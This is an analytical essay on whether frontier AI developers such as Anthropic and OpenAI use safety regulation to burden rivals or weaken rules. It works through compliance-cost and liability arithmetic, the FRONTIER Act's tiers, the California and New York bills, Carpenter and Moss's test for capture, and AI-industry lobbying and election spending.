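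Suppose a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue pays $20 million a year, or 0.1% of revenue, to comply with a disclosure law. If the law also let it charge 0.2% more without losing customers, it would take in an extra $40 million and end up $20 million ahead.

A fixed cost gives a rival no reason to raise its prices. If a startup must pay $20 million however much it sells, its most profitable price stays the same. A fixed cost helps the large company mainly by causing rivals to close, sell themselves or never start. Suppose the law drives out startups with combined revenue of $100 million, half of their business moves to the large company, and half of that revenue is profit. The large company gains $25 million, or $5 million after paying its own $20 million compliance cost. If only a third of the business moved, the company would be worse off.

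A company that gains from a rule may have allies who sincerely want it. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), the economist Bruce Yandle used the example of laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained a day without legal competition. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the law, and the bootleggers could support it quietly. In 2023, the investor Marc Andreessen applied this to AI, describing safety advocates as the Baptists and chief executives who would profit from barriers to startups as the bootleggers.

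A Sunday ban on alcohol sales might reduce drunkenness and also enrich bootleggers, so Yandle's account does not show that a rule is bad. It does suggest looking at the rule's details. A 1977 amendment to the Clean Air Act led regulators to require sulphur-removing equipment on new coal plants, even those burning low-sulphur coal. Environmental groups supported the amendment, and so did eastern mining interests, whose high-sulphur coal was losing customers to cleaner western coal. A simple limit on emissions would have protected the air without favouring the eastern mines. The equivalent in AI would be a provision that raises rivals' costs but does little to reduce risk.

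### What a $20 million rule costs three companies

Suppose a disclosure law costs every company it covers $20 million a year, whatever the company's size.

| Yearly revenue | Cost with no exemption | Cost if the law exempts companies under $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 0.1% of revenue | 0.1% of revenue |
| $600 million | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| $100 million | 20% | Nothing |

The law might force the smallest company to close if it had no exemption. With the exemption, the $600 million company carries the heaviest burden relative to revenue, 33 times that of the largest company. Real developers can be even larger. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, reported that Anthropic's revenue had reached a yearly rate of $65 billion by August. For a company that size, $20 million is 0.03% of annual revenue.

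A revenue threshold also discourages companies just below it from growing. A company with $490 million in revenue and a 25% profit margin earns $122.5 million. If it crosses a $500 million threshold and compliance costs $20 million, it needs $570 million in revenue to earn the same profit. It might instead turn away customers or sell itself to a large developer that already complies.

The example exaggerates the difference between companies, because compliance costs are not entirely fixed. A developer that releases ten models a year has to write more reports than one that releases a single model, and a small company's framework may be much shorter.

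### Which rivals the thresholds would catch

As Amodei proposed, Anthropic's framework would cover only developers that meet both a computing test (10^25 operations) and a money test ($500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending). The FRONTIER Act, the House bill from Obernolte and Trahan, divides developers into three tiers, and each tier adds duties to those of the tiers below it. Rep. Lori Trahan's office summarises the tiers as follows:

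| Tier | Threshold | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | A model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report safety incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending, both over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire a yearly auditor; register |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending, both over three years | Pay a licensed body to assess safety continually |

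The bill counts affiliates' revenue and spending toward a developer's total, so a large company could not avoid a tier by moving its AI work into a small subsidiary. The very large tier would probably contain about five companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so the most expensive duties would fall on the companies accused of wanting to burden smaller rivals.

The large tier starts much lower, at revenue of $50 million over three years. That is about $17 million a year, less than the assumed $20 million cost of compliance. But a company in that tier also spends an average of at least $333 million a year on AI, and the compliance cost is 6% of that. For a developer funded mainly by investors, spending is a better guide than revenue to what it can afford.

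Investors valued Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, at $32 billion in 2025, although it had no product on sale. California's SB 53 exempts developers without revenue from its heavier duties, however much they spend. Anthropic's framework would cover such a developer once it spent more than $1 billion on research and trained a model using more than 10^25 operations. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would keep it in the lowest tier until its revenue passed $50 million. Anthropic's proposal is therefore harder than the House bill on a potential rival like Safe Superintelligence, though a company that spends $1 billion on research can easily afford an audit.

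The revenue threshold could also cover a successful startup. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, said in November 2025 that its revenue had passed a yearly rate of $1 billion. The threshold is $500 million in yearly revenue, and WIRED quoted Anthropic's Cesar Fernandez as saying it was "hard to imagine a startup meeting that threshold." Anysphere has bought models from Anthropic, competed with Anthropic's coding tool and begun to train its own models. Anthropic's framework would cover the company if one of its models took more than 10^25 operations to train, but the FRONTIER Act would cover it only if the model passed 10^26.

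Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, face some extra duties. Under the U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act, releasing a model's weights can count as a substantial modification, so a developer that has already reported on the model may have to report again before the release. A power to block releases would burden these developers more. A company can withdraw a model from its own servers but cannot recall downloaded copies, so a cautious regulator might demand stronger evidence of safety before an open release.

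The bill could also burden a small company that fine-tunes someone else's open-weight model, because it counts the computing used for the original training run as well as for fine-tuning. If the original run took more than 10^26 operations, the company might become a frontier developer even if it had little revenue, since the lowest tier has no minimum. A court might instead count only the computing that the company did itself, and Congress could settle the question by adding a sentence to the bill.

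The FRONTIER Act covers foreign developers that do business in the United States. But a Chinese company with no American assets could ignore a fine, and an order from the commerce secretary would not remove model weights that people had already downloaded. American developers might then pay for compliance while some of their cheapest rivals did not, which would put the American companies at a disadvantage. That would change if the government banned American cloud companies from hosting models that had not passed its tests.

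### David Sacks's charge

Since October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was President Trump's AI adviser and now co-chairs his council on science and technology, has accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture. He repeated the charge on a podcast in August 2026, saying Anthropic was using fear to win strict rules that only it could easily meet. He also compared an AI agency to the DMV, the state office where Americans queue for driving licences, and warned that China would not slow its own companies this way.

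Two months later Sacks commented on the draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he thought some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that its threshold of 10^25 operations would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". After Amodei's November essay on federal legislation, Sacks called the new plan regulatory capture too. He wrote that its fixed costs would suit big labs but not "the long tail of small custom models" that businesses use (VandeHei and Allen, *AI leaders beg*, 2026).

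Sacks's strongest point is about the computing threshold. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* puts it at about a hundredth of the computing used to build leading models. A rough calculation of how much this matters starts by assuming that a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour.

| Operations used in training | Cost of the computing | A $20 million compliance cost adds |
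|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | $14 million | About 140% |
| 10^26 | $140 million | 14% |
| 10^27 | $1.4 billion | 1.4% |

The compliance cost is negligible for a company that can pay for a frontier model, but for a startup training a model with 10^25 operations, it would be larger than the computing bill. If a law used that threshold alone, Sacks would be right that it kept startups out, and more of them would reach the threshold each year as computing became cheaper.

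The money test in Anthropic's June framework is the main safeguard against burdening smaller rivals. A startup with $100 million in revenue and a modest research budget would be exempt however much computing it used. So would most of the businesses with small custom models that Sacks mentions. A large bank might spend enough on AI research to meet the money test, but the rules would cover it only if it also trained a model above the computing threshold. The FRONTIER Act's thresholds start higher, and officials would have to review them at least every two years and could raise but not lower them.

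Amodei replied to the August charge on X, writing that Anthropic tries to design proposals that slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. He pointed out that SB 53 and SB 1047 both exempted companies below a certain size, and that Anthropic had objected that SB 1047's threshold was too low. He also said the company had asked for stricter tests of frontier models than of weaker ones. The FRONTIER Act's supporters defend it in similar terms, and a statement carried by Capitol Releases said the bill focused on only a "handful" of companies.

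Amodei's description of the two California bills is broadly accurate, but two of his other positions could help Anthropic against competitors. He supports testing open-weight models as they approach the frontier, and those models compete with Claude on price. He also wants legal limits on the pace of development. These limits would let the leading companies spend less on racing one another, and would keep them in front if the limits also applied to companies that were catching up. Amodei says Anthropic's preferred version would slow only the very best models, but whether a law did that would depend on its text.

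Kahn accepts that large companies can comply more easily but doubts that this is a decisive objection to regulation. Restaurant chains cope with safety rules more easily than family restaurants do, yet San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants, and the public is better off with rules on food safety. The comparison has limits, since opening a restaurant is far cheaper than training a frontier model, but the high cost of training also makes compliance a smaller part of what keeps new companies out of frontier AI. Amodei likewise argues that AI concentrates power mainly because of the computing it needs.

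*Anthropic Armageddon*, a column in the conservative Washington Examiner, argued that Amodei's financial stake is a reason for scepticism. It is, but the same applies to Sacks, who co-founded a venture capital firm that invests in startups. Neither man's financial interest shows whether the proposed rules would keep competitors out.

### Companies and investors on the unexpected side

Google and Meta objected to SB 1047, while Anthropic cautiously supported the final version and Musk endorsed it, although xAI was even smaller than Anthropic. If large companies wanted rules that only they could afford, Google and Meta should have welcomed the bill, because a fixed compliance cost would have mattered least to the biggest companies. A cost of $20 million would have been 0.006% of the revenue of Google's parent company, which took in about $350 billion in 2024, but 2% of Anthropic's, which reached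 a yearly rate of about $1 billion at the end of that year.

The bill's $100 million threshold for training costs partly explains this, because it spared most startups. Large companies would have paid most of the cost and gained few customers from failing rivals, so the bill probably didn't meet Salop and Scheffman's condition for a profitable rule.

A rule can also burden one large company more than another. SB 1047 would have been hardest on Meta, which released its models' weights. Anthropic kept its weights private and had published a voluntary safety policy in 2023, so it already did much of what the bill required. Anthropic could therefore have supported the bill to burden Meta rather than startups. But OpenAI and Google opposed the bill even though they also kept their best models private and had published similar policies by May 2024, so a cost advantage over Meta was evidently not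 enough to win their support.

The behavior of investors in small companies is just as hard to reconcile with the theory. Andreessen Horowitz, Marc Andreessen's venture capital firm, and Y Combinator, which funds very young startups, campaigned against SB 1047 even though it exempted nearly all the companies they backed. If exemptions gave startups an advantage over large developers, their investors should have welcomed the bill.

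A venture capital fund may oppose a rule even if it exempts most of the fund's companies, because the fund's profit depends on the few that outgrow the exemption. If a fund puts $10 million into each of 50 startups, for example, 48 might fail or stay small, while two grow into companies worth billions and produce nearly all of the profit. Many startups also build their products on open-weight models from large developers and would suffer if those developers stopped releasing them. Some investors also own parts of the large companies. Andreessen Horowitz, for example, has invested in both OpenAI and xAI.

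Anthropic's draft federal bill does not fit the theory well either. Hiring an evaluator and meeting security standards would be relatively cheap for a company of Anthropic's size, so a company trying to burden smaller competitors would probably have made those duties strict. Hashim saw Anthropic's business interests behind the draft, but he complained that it was too weak. A weak bill saves Anthropic money but puts little burden on its competitors.

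### Would liability burden new companies too?

Liability affects small companies differently from a fixed cost because it grows with use and a company can't pay more than it owns. Suppose the three companies in the compliance example each have assets equal to one year's revenue, and their ordinary lawsuits and risk of catastrophe are proportional to revenue. The largest, the hypothetical $20 billion company, faces 100 lawsuits a year at $5 million each and a 1% yearly chance of causing $100 billion of harm. The smallest has a two-hundredth of the revenue, lawsuits and risk.

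| Yearly revenue | Expected cost of ordinary lawsuits | Expected cost of a catastrophe to the company |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 2.5% of revenue | 1% of revenue |
| $600 million | 2.5% | 0.03% |
| $100 million | 2.5% | 0.005% |

Ordinary lawsuits take the same share of revenue from all three, and liability for a catastrophe costs the largest company by far the most. Even if the smallest company's model were as dangerous as the largest one's, neither company could lose more than its assets, so the expected cost would be 1% of revenue for both. A disclosure law with no exemption would take 200 times as large a share of revenue from the smallest company as from the largest. An incumbent that wanted to hold back new competitors would therefore choose disclosure laws over liability, as the companies are accused of doing.

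The idea that large AI companies support disclosure laws to burden smaller rivals is much less convincing when those laws exempt small companies. A company below a $500 million threshold pays nothing for disclosure but can still be sued, so only liability burdens it.

One lawsuit can also do more damage than the averages suggest. The smallest company expects one ordinary claim every two years, but a $5 million judgment would take 5% of that year's revenue, before the cost of lawyers and discovery. A young company with little cash might not survive it. But if a startup built its product on a large developer's model, claimants may pursue the richer company, as Ball warned, which makes liability even less attractive to an incumbent.

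A liability shield can favour large companies more directly, as Illinois's SB 3444 would have done by leaving smaller developers unprotected. Anthropic opposed that bill, and its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, says the company's own federal draft preserved state common law on liability (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). The draft therefore kept a risk that is greater for Anthropic than for a startup with few assets.

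Compulsory insurance could turn liability into a barrier to new companies. At a fair price, $100 billion of cover would cost the largest company in the example $1 billion a year and the smallest $5 million, or 5% of revenue for each. But no insurer offers close to that much, and a startup could not set aside $100 billion itself, as a trillion-dollar company perhaps could. A large developer that wanted to keep startups out would therefore have good reason to ask for compulsory insurance. None of the six companies is known to have done so, probably because they care more about limiting their own liability than about raising startups' costs.

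## What is the evidence that AI policy has been captured by industry?

When David Sacks accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture, he means that it wants rules too expensive for smaller companies to follow, which resembles Stigler's theory. Other critics use the phrase to mean almost the opposite, that an industry keeps its rules weak or prevents them altogether. Lobbying alone does not prove either charge, because legislators need to hear from the people who build AI models, and a law that a company wanted may still be good.

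### A test for capture

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define capture as a process in which an industry deliberately and repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. They ask anyone who alleges capture to show three things:

- what the public interest requires, stated clearly enough for others to dispute it;
- a shift in policy away from the public interest and towards the industry's;
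- deliberate action by the industry that plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Carpenter and Moss think people diagnose capture far too easily. They give the example of a murder case in which neighbours heard the victim arguing with his son a few days earlier. The police should question the son, but the argument alone is not enough to convict him. An industry's motive for wanting a rule, or its profit from one, is also only a reason to investigate, because almost any rule leaves some company better off.

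In an 1892 letter, Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president against trying to abolish the federal railroad commission. Olney expected that the commission would satisfy the public's demand for supervision, that its supervision would be mostly nominal, and that it would grow more sympathetic to the railroads with age. Scholars have often cited the letter as evidence that the railroads captured the commission, but it shows only what Olney predicted. A similar memo from an AI company would reveal the company's intentions but not whether it succeeded.

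Capture can also weaken or prevent regulation, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. They think it accounts for most of the plausible cases in recent decades and treat preemption as one of its methods. In the 1990s and early 2000s, for example, two federal agencies ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to the banks they supervised.

Capture is also a matter of degree. Suppose a safety law, as first drafted, would be worth $100 million a year to the public after costs. If lobbying reduces that to $40 million, Carpenter and Moss would call the capture weak, because the public is still better off with the law. If lobbying turns the law into a net loss of $20 million a year, the capture is strong, and repeal may be the best answer. Rejecting the weakly captured law because companies had influenced it would cost the public $40 million a year.

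The public interest is the hardest part of the test to define. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggested looking to statutes that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld. An agency that ignored its statute to please an industry would have departed from the public interest. This standard is less useful for frontier AI, because most accusations of capture concern how legislators wrote a statute or why they failed to pass one.

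### What policy experts have noticed

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 interviews with AI policy experts, held in January and February 2024. The experts included current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. None worked at the time for a company that develops general-purpose AI models. The interviewer showed them a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

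| Channel of influence | What it means | Interviews that named it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, testimony | 13 |
| Academic capture | Funding or promoting researchers who may influence officials | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding information or releasing it selectively | 9 |
| Status | Officials' deference to executives' expertise or prestige | 7 |
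| Media capture | Influencing journalists | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Paying for campaigns or giving personal benefits | 4 |

These numbers count the experts who noticed each channel and don't measure its effect on policy. Fifteen people can see a company promoting its own safety policy as a model for legislation without knowing whether any legislator changed a vote. The list may also have prompted some answers, and outsiders are more likely to know about a public campaign than a private threat.

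The interviews are more informative about what capture might look like. One former congressional staffer compared arguing with an AI company over technical details to arguing with the military about strategy. The military knows more statistics and can always produce new ones, so a legislator who argues over statistics will probably lose. Most of the experts feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and one of them thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a single training run might cost a billion dollars.

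In 17 interviews, most of the experts did not believe that companies had already captured American AI policy. They also disagreed about what the policy should achieve. They named 14 goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, but no other goal came up in more than seven. If experts agree this little, anyone who alleges capture will have trouble stating a public interest that others accept.

Researchers at Edinburgh and three other universities studied news articles about major AI events, rather than interviews, and found 27 patterns of corporate influence, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*. News coverage is a good record of what companies tried in public, but it misses much of their private lobbying and seldom shows what changed an official's mind.

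### Evidence in public comments

A federal agency normally has to invite and consider public comments before issuing a rule. Some scholars worry that companies use this process to overwhelm officials with technical material that nobody else can match. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this in comments on AI.

They found 40 proposed rules and requests for information, from 10 agencies, that concerned AI and led to some government response. These had drawn 13,698 comments. Removing duplicates, comments shorter than two pages and unusable files left 2,664. They used a language model to find every citation in these comments and checked the results against comments they had labelled by hand. They then compared how much evidence each kind of commenter cited in comments of equal length.

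| Commenter | All citations, compared with businesses | Research articles | Legal sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 2.4 times as many | About 8 times | No clear difference |
| Civil society groups | 2.3 times | 3.4 times | 2.2 times |
| Government bodies | 2.2 times | 5.6 times | No clear difference |
| Trade associations | 1.7 times | No clear difference | 3.3 times |
| Individuals | 0.6 times | 0.6 times | 0.5 times |

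Businesses cited less evidence than every group except individuals. Tran and colleagues had also expected businesses to cite their own work more than others did, but found no reliable difference. They examined 779 organisations for self-citation, and 38 of them accounted for 55% of all self-citations. Those 38 included 13 civil society groups and 10 businesses.

The study is good evidence against the theory that companies dominate public comments by citing more research than anyone else. It is much weaker evidence about whether companies control the information that officials receive, because a developer can describe its own test results without citing anything, and officials may have nobody else to ask. Trade associations have a high rate of legal citations, which suggests that companies leave some of the formal argument to them. The business category covers all kinds of companies, so it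 may not reflect how frontier developers behave.

Tran and colleagues did not measure whether comments changed any rule, partly because many of the 40 proceedings have not produced one. Earlier research they cite found that business comments had disproportionate influence on final rules in other fields, so fewer citations may not mean less influence.

### The argument that safety science is too young

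*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) argues that a company's safety work can also help it avoid binding rules. A company promises to add certain safeguards if tests show that a model has reached a dangerous level of capability. It presents these tests as rigorous, which makes the promise credible. When legislators propose a compulsory version, the company replies that the science of testing is too immature to write into law. Governments and universities then do more research on testing, which makes the voluntary promises more credible.

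OpenAI called the science of risk evaluation "nascent" in a 2023 submission to the US government, and Anthropic made a similar point about SB 1047 in 2024. A test may be good enough for a careful company to delay a release but too unreliable for a court to impose a fine. The argument that tests are too unreliable for legal use becomes suspicious if the company never says how reliable they would have to be.

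The companies' later actions only partly fit this account. Anthropic argued that because the science was immature, policy should rely more on liability, not on voluntary promises alone. By June 2026 both companies were asking for some form of compulsory testing. California's SB 53 turned voluntary safety frameworks into a legal duty, so the companies' promises became a model for legislation rather than a permanent substitute for it. But SB 53 leaves most of a framework's content to the developer, so the companies still influenced what the law requires.

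Yew and Judge give a clearer example of policy moving towards a company's request. In 2021 Google asked the EU to exclude open-source software from its AI Act, and the final law exempts open-source AI systems except in certain categories, such as high-risk uses. However, nonprofits such as Creative Commons also wanted protection for open-source developers, so Google's request may not be what persuaded legislators.

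Yew and Judge do not claim that the safety measures are useless. They mostly describe how the measures can affect regulation rather than prove what companies intended. Their account plausibly explains how capture could happen, but Carpenter and Moss would require evidence that a company used the argument deliberately and that it changed a law.

### Lobbying and election spending

Companies have to disclose how much they spend on federal lobbying. In 2024 Meta spent about $24 million, Google's parent company about $15 million and Microsoft about $10 million, though these totals cover all their lobbying, including on taxes and privacy, not just AI. OpenAI spent $1.76 million, almost seven times its 2023 total, and Anthropic spent $720,000, more than twice its 2023 total. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which the number of lobbyists working on AI rose by 120% in 2023, with industry hiring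 85% of them. These figures measure how much companies lobby, but not whether their lobbying changed any legislation.

Election spending has grown much faster. Leading the Future is a network of super PACs that wants a single federal framework to override stricter state laws, including those on liability. According to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, the network's super PACs have raised $80.8 million and spent $37.6 million on 50 races. The founders of Andreessen Horowitz gave $50 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife personally gave $25 million. NOTUS (2026) reported a total of $125 million for the second half of 2025 alone, but that figure came from the network and includes its nonprofits, which do not have to name their donors.

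In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safety rules. Fortune (2026) reported that by late June, groups such as Public First Action had spent nearly $28 million on elections, while groups such as Leading the Future had spent $22 million. The side that wanted more regulation had spent more, and much of its money also came from a frontier developer.

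The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City, where one candidate was Alex Bores, the state legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act. The two networks spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing him, according to an Intercept analysis cited in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against him, which implies that about $13 million supported him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher in June.

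| Race | Leading the Future's spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York, 12th House district, primary | $8.2 million against Alex Bores | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate, general election | $5.2 million for Darline Graham | Graham lost |
| Illinois, 2nd House district, primary | $1.4 million for Jesse Jackson Jr. | Jackson lost |
| Illinois, 8th House district, primary | $1.1 million for Melissa Bean | Bean won |
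| Texas, 8th House district, primary | $500,000 for Jessica Steinmann | Steinmann won |

The Illinois results come from a campaign map by Guardrails Alliance (2026). Steinmann was one of three Republicans the network helped in the March primaries, all in seats that Republicans were almost certain to hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026). Steinmann also had President Trump's endorsement. A committee that backs likely winners will have a good record even if its money doesn't affect the results, although the winners may still be grateful for the help.

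The network was more cautious in the general election. Bot Mutiny notes that by October 26 the network had spent only $7.4 million on general election races and reported $34 million in cash. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes AI super PACs changing their tactics because both parties' voters had turned against them. The super PACs' largest general election bet failed in South Carolina, and most of the Republicans they supported lost (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Democrats won control of Congress, helped by voters' anger over data centers (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*).

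Campaign spending against one candidate can also influence other legislators. A legislator who saw Leading the Future spend $8.2 million against Bores might decide not to sponsor a similar bill. One expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed said that many elected officials took Andreessen Horowitz's 2023 promise of political donations as a warning against any AI regulation. But Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) described Bores's defeat as unlikely to frighten other candidates away from AI safety, and Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act the next month.

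### Influence through expertise

Officials who know little about AI may depend on companies to explain it. Dickinson considers this a main reason capture is more likely in AI than in slower-moving fields, because the companies that supply the expertise also have an interest in the outcome.

*Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026) reports that in late May 2026 a nonprofit linked to the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, took a dozen congressional staffers to Austin for three days. They met executives and lobbyists from Google, Nvidia, Dell and other companies that wanted Congress to preempt state laws. The group included senior lawyers for the House subcommittee that oversees AI and aides to two leaders of the House Democrats' AI task force. Four days after the staffers returned, Obernolte and Trahan released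 their draft bill, which would ban state laws about AI development for three years, and the trade association praised it.

The 269-page draft could hardly have been written in four days, so although the timing looks suspicious, the trip could more plausibly have influenced later changes. But the changes made in July did not all favor industry. The sponsors narrowed the preemption clause to a few kinds of state duty, though they also removed its three-year limit. The trip is good evidence that companies can buy the attention of important staff, but not that they determined the text.

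People also move between government and industry. Wei and colleagues describe how a senior aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, joined Microsoft as a policy executive. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum. In the other direction, Sriram Krishnan left Andreessen Horowitz to advise the White House on AI, and Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, became head of safety at the government's AI Safety Institute in 2024. Such people may favour their old colleagues, but they may also know which of a company's claims to doubt. Christiano, for example, had already founded a nonprofit that tested models for dangerous capabilities.

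In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements to give the AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, access to new models and to work with it on methods for evaluating them. The AI Now Institute took the agreements as a sign that the government had accepted regulation led by the industry's own experts. Some proposals for federal testing would continue this arrangement by having government evaluators develop their methods with the companies they test.

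Cooperation helps because a company's engineers know how to get the best performance out of its model, and a clumsy test might miss a dangerous ability. But the choice of method can decide the result. Suppose an evaluator gives a model 100 hacking tasks and must decide how many it can solve before it counts as dangerous. A model that solves 60 exceeds a limit of 50 but not a limit of 70, so a company that helps choose the limit has influenced the result before the test begins. The government could reduce this risk by taking engineers' advice on how to run the model while setting the limit itself, publishing its reasons and keeping some tasks secret.

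Private evaluators have a similar problem if developers pay them. Yew and Judge compare them with credit rating agencies, which took fees from the banks whose bonds they rated and so had a reason to give those bonds high ratings. Illinois's SB 315 forbids fees that depend on an audit's findings, but a developer could still hire a more lenient auditor the next year.

### Which parts of the test the evidence meets

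There is plenty of evidence that frontier AI companies have tried to influence policy by lobbying, funding candidates and proposing legal text. It is harder to show that these efforts changed policy in a way that harmed the public.

| Episode | Did policy move towards what companies wanted? | Main difficulty in calling it capture |
|---|---|---|
| Veto of SB 1047, 2024 | Yes | Newsom gave a policy reason, and one large developer cautiously supported the bill |
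| Senate vote on the ten-year ban on state AI laws, 2025 | No | The industry's side lost |
| Rewriting of the RAISE Act, 2025–2026 | Mostly | The final law also created an office that can write new rules |
| Executive order against state AI laws, December 2025 | Yes | The administration had its own reasons, and the states kept legislating |
| SB 3444, 2026 | No | The Illinois bill never came close to passing |

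The RAISE Act is probably the best candidate for corrosive capture. The final law was much weaker than the version New York's legislature first passed, which trade associations opposed. If that first vote reflected the public interest, policy moved away from the public interest after industry pressure. But legislators also approved the replacement, and Governor Hochul wanted a law closer to California's, so she had a reason to seek many of the same changes anyway. Even if companies caused the changes, the capture would be weak, because New York still gained a disclosure law.

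Amodei's account of the negotiations over SB 1047 suggests that the large companies' opposition mattered to Newsom. But Newsom vetoed the bill even after Anthropic had cautiously supported it. He was also elected, as the legislators were, so the legislature's vote does not establish what the public interest was.

The federal record is also mixed. Singularity Weblog's *Above the Law* reports that after Congress refused to suspend state AI laws, President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge them in court and threatened to withhold broadband money from some states. OpenAI and Google had requested relief from state laws, but Trump and Sacks already opposed strict AI regulation, so the companies may have requested what the administration wanted anyway. The order did not repeal any state law, and Hochul signed the first version of the RAISE Act eight days later.

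The Senate's 99–1 vote against the ten-year ban is the clearest sign that the industry does not control Congress. Opposition was weaker than the margin suggests, because even Ted Cruz, the ban's main supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed. But lobbyists for the largest technology companies wanted the ban, and they lost to an alliance that included Anthropic and state officials from both parties.

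Defeats like this are weaker evidence against industry influence over the details of legislation. Voters and reporters notice a ten-year ban on state laws, but few follow how a bill defines a safety incident or who chooses an evaluator's methods. Companies may therefore still get their way on many technical provisions, even when they lose the public fights. So far the evidence is consistent with weak capture of particular provisions, but it does not show that companies have repeatedly turned AI policy as a whole against the public interest.

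The test will be easier to apply once agencies start enforcing the new laws. New York's AI office will have a statute to follow from January 2027, and researchers will be able to compare the statute's requirements with the rules the office writes, the incidents it investigates and the penalties the state seeks. If the office repeatedly excused violations after meeting with the companies concerned, that would be much stronger evidence of capture than any bill has yet provided.

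## Why do one company's lobbying positions conflict?

A critic who accuses a company of capturing regulation has to show what the company was trying to do, which is difficult when it seems to want incompatible things. In April 2026, OpenAI testified for SB 3444, the Illinois bill that would have shielded developers from lawsuits over catastrophes. In May it rejected the liability shield and endorsed SB 315, a stricter bill that several trade associations opposed. Its president and his wife had also given $25 million to a political network that spent millions against the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, a law OpenAI later praised.

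A company's lobbying positions may conflict because the people who work there disagree and nobody has reconciled what they do in the company's name. Critics and defenders often treat a company instead as a unitary actor, an organisation that behaves like one person with consistent aims. Even a unitary company might take conflicting positions on purpose, so that it does well whichever side wins.

### How organisations reach decisions

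The political scientist Graham Allison studied this problem in governments. In *Essence of Decision* (1971), he explained the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 with three models.

- **Rational actor:** A government compares its options and picks the best one, as a sensible person would. An analyst who sees Soviet missiles in Cuba asks what the Soviet Union could gain by putting them there.
- **Organisational process:** A government is a set of departments that follow their own routines. Soviet crews laid out the missile sites in Cuba much as they did at home, which helped American analysts recognise them, although Soviet leaders wanted secrecy.
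- **Governmental politics:** Officials with different jobs and amounts of power bargain with one another, and the result may be something that none of them wanted at the start.

All three models can explain OpenAI's testimony for SB 3444. A rational OpenAI might have judged the liability shield worth the criticism it would attract. Alternatively, its state lobbyists may have routinely supported any bill that cut duplicate paperwork, and backed this one without asking colleagues about liability. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) had already asked California to accept European or federal safety commitments in place of its own rules, and SB 3444 offered similar substitutes. Under the political model, lobbyists, lawyers and safety researchers disagreed about the bill, and the researchers gained influence after the bill embarrassed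 the company.

Richard Cyert and James March applied similar ideas to companies in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). They described a firm as a coalition of people who have different goals and leave most of their conflicts unresolved. Each department solves its own part of a problem by its own standards. Managers accept any outcome that meets everyone's minimum demands and deal with goals one at a time. A factory may keep production steady one month to please its engineers and take a rush order the next to please its sales staff, without anyone comparing the two decisions.

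A company with more money than it needs can leave more of these conflicts unresolved. A frontier developer that has raised billions of dollars can employ both researchers who warn of catastrophes and lobbyists who oppose laws meant to prevent them.

Anthropic's draft federal bill, which was weaker than the company's published framework, may be an example of unresolved conflict. Amodei said he had not read the text, which was written hastily. Cyert and March would expect a busy firm to contradict itself in this way. But Amodei had a reason to prefer this explanation, because seeming careless would damage Anthropic's reputation less than seeming insincere.

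David Hart's 2004 article *"Business" Is Not an Interest Group* questions whether whole industries share a position. People join an interest group because they share a political aim, whereas a company brings together employees, customers and investors to make and sell something, and politics is secondary. Hart therefore wanted scholars to study each company's political aims individually.

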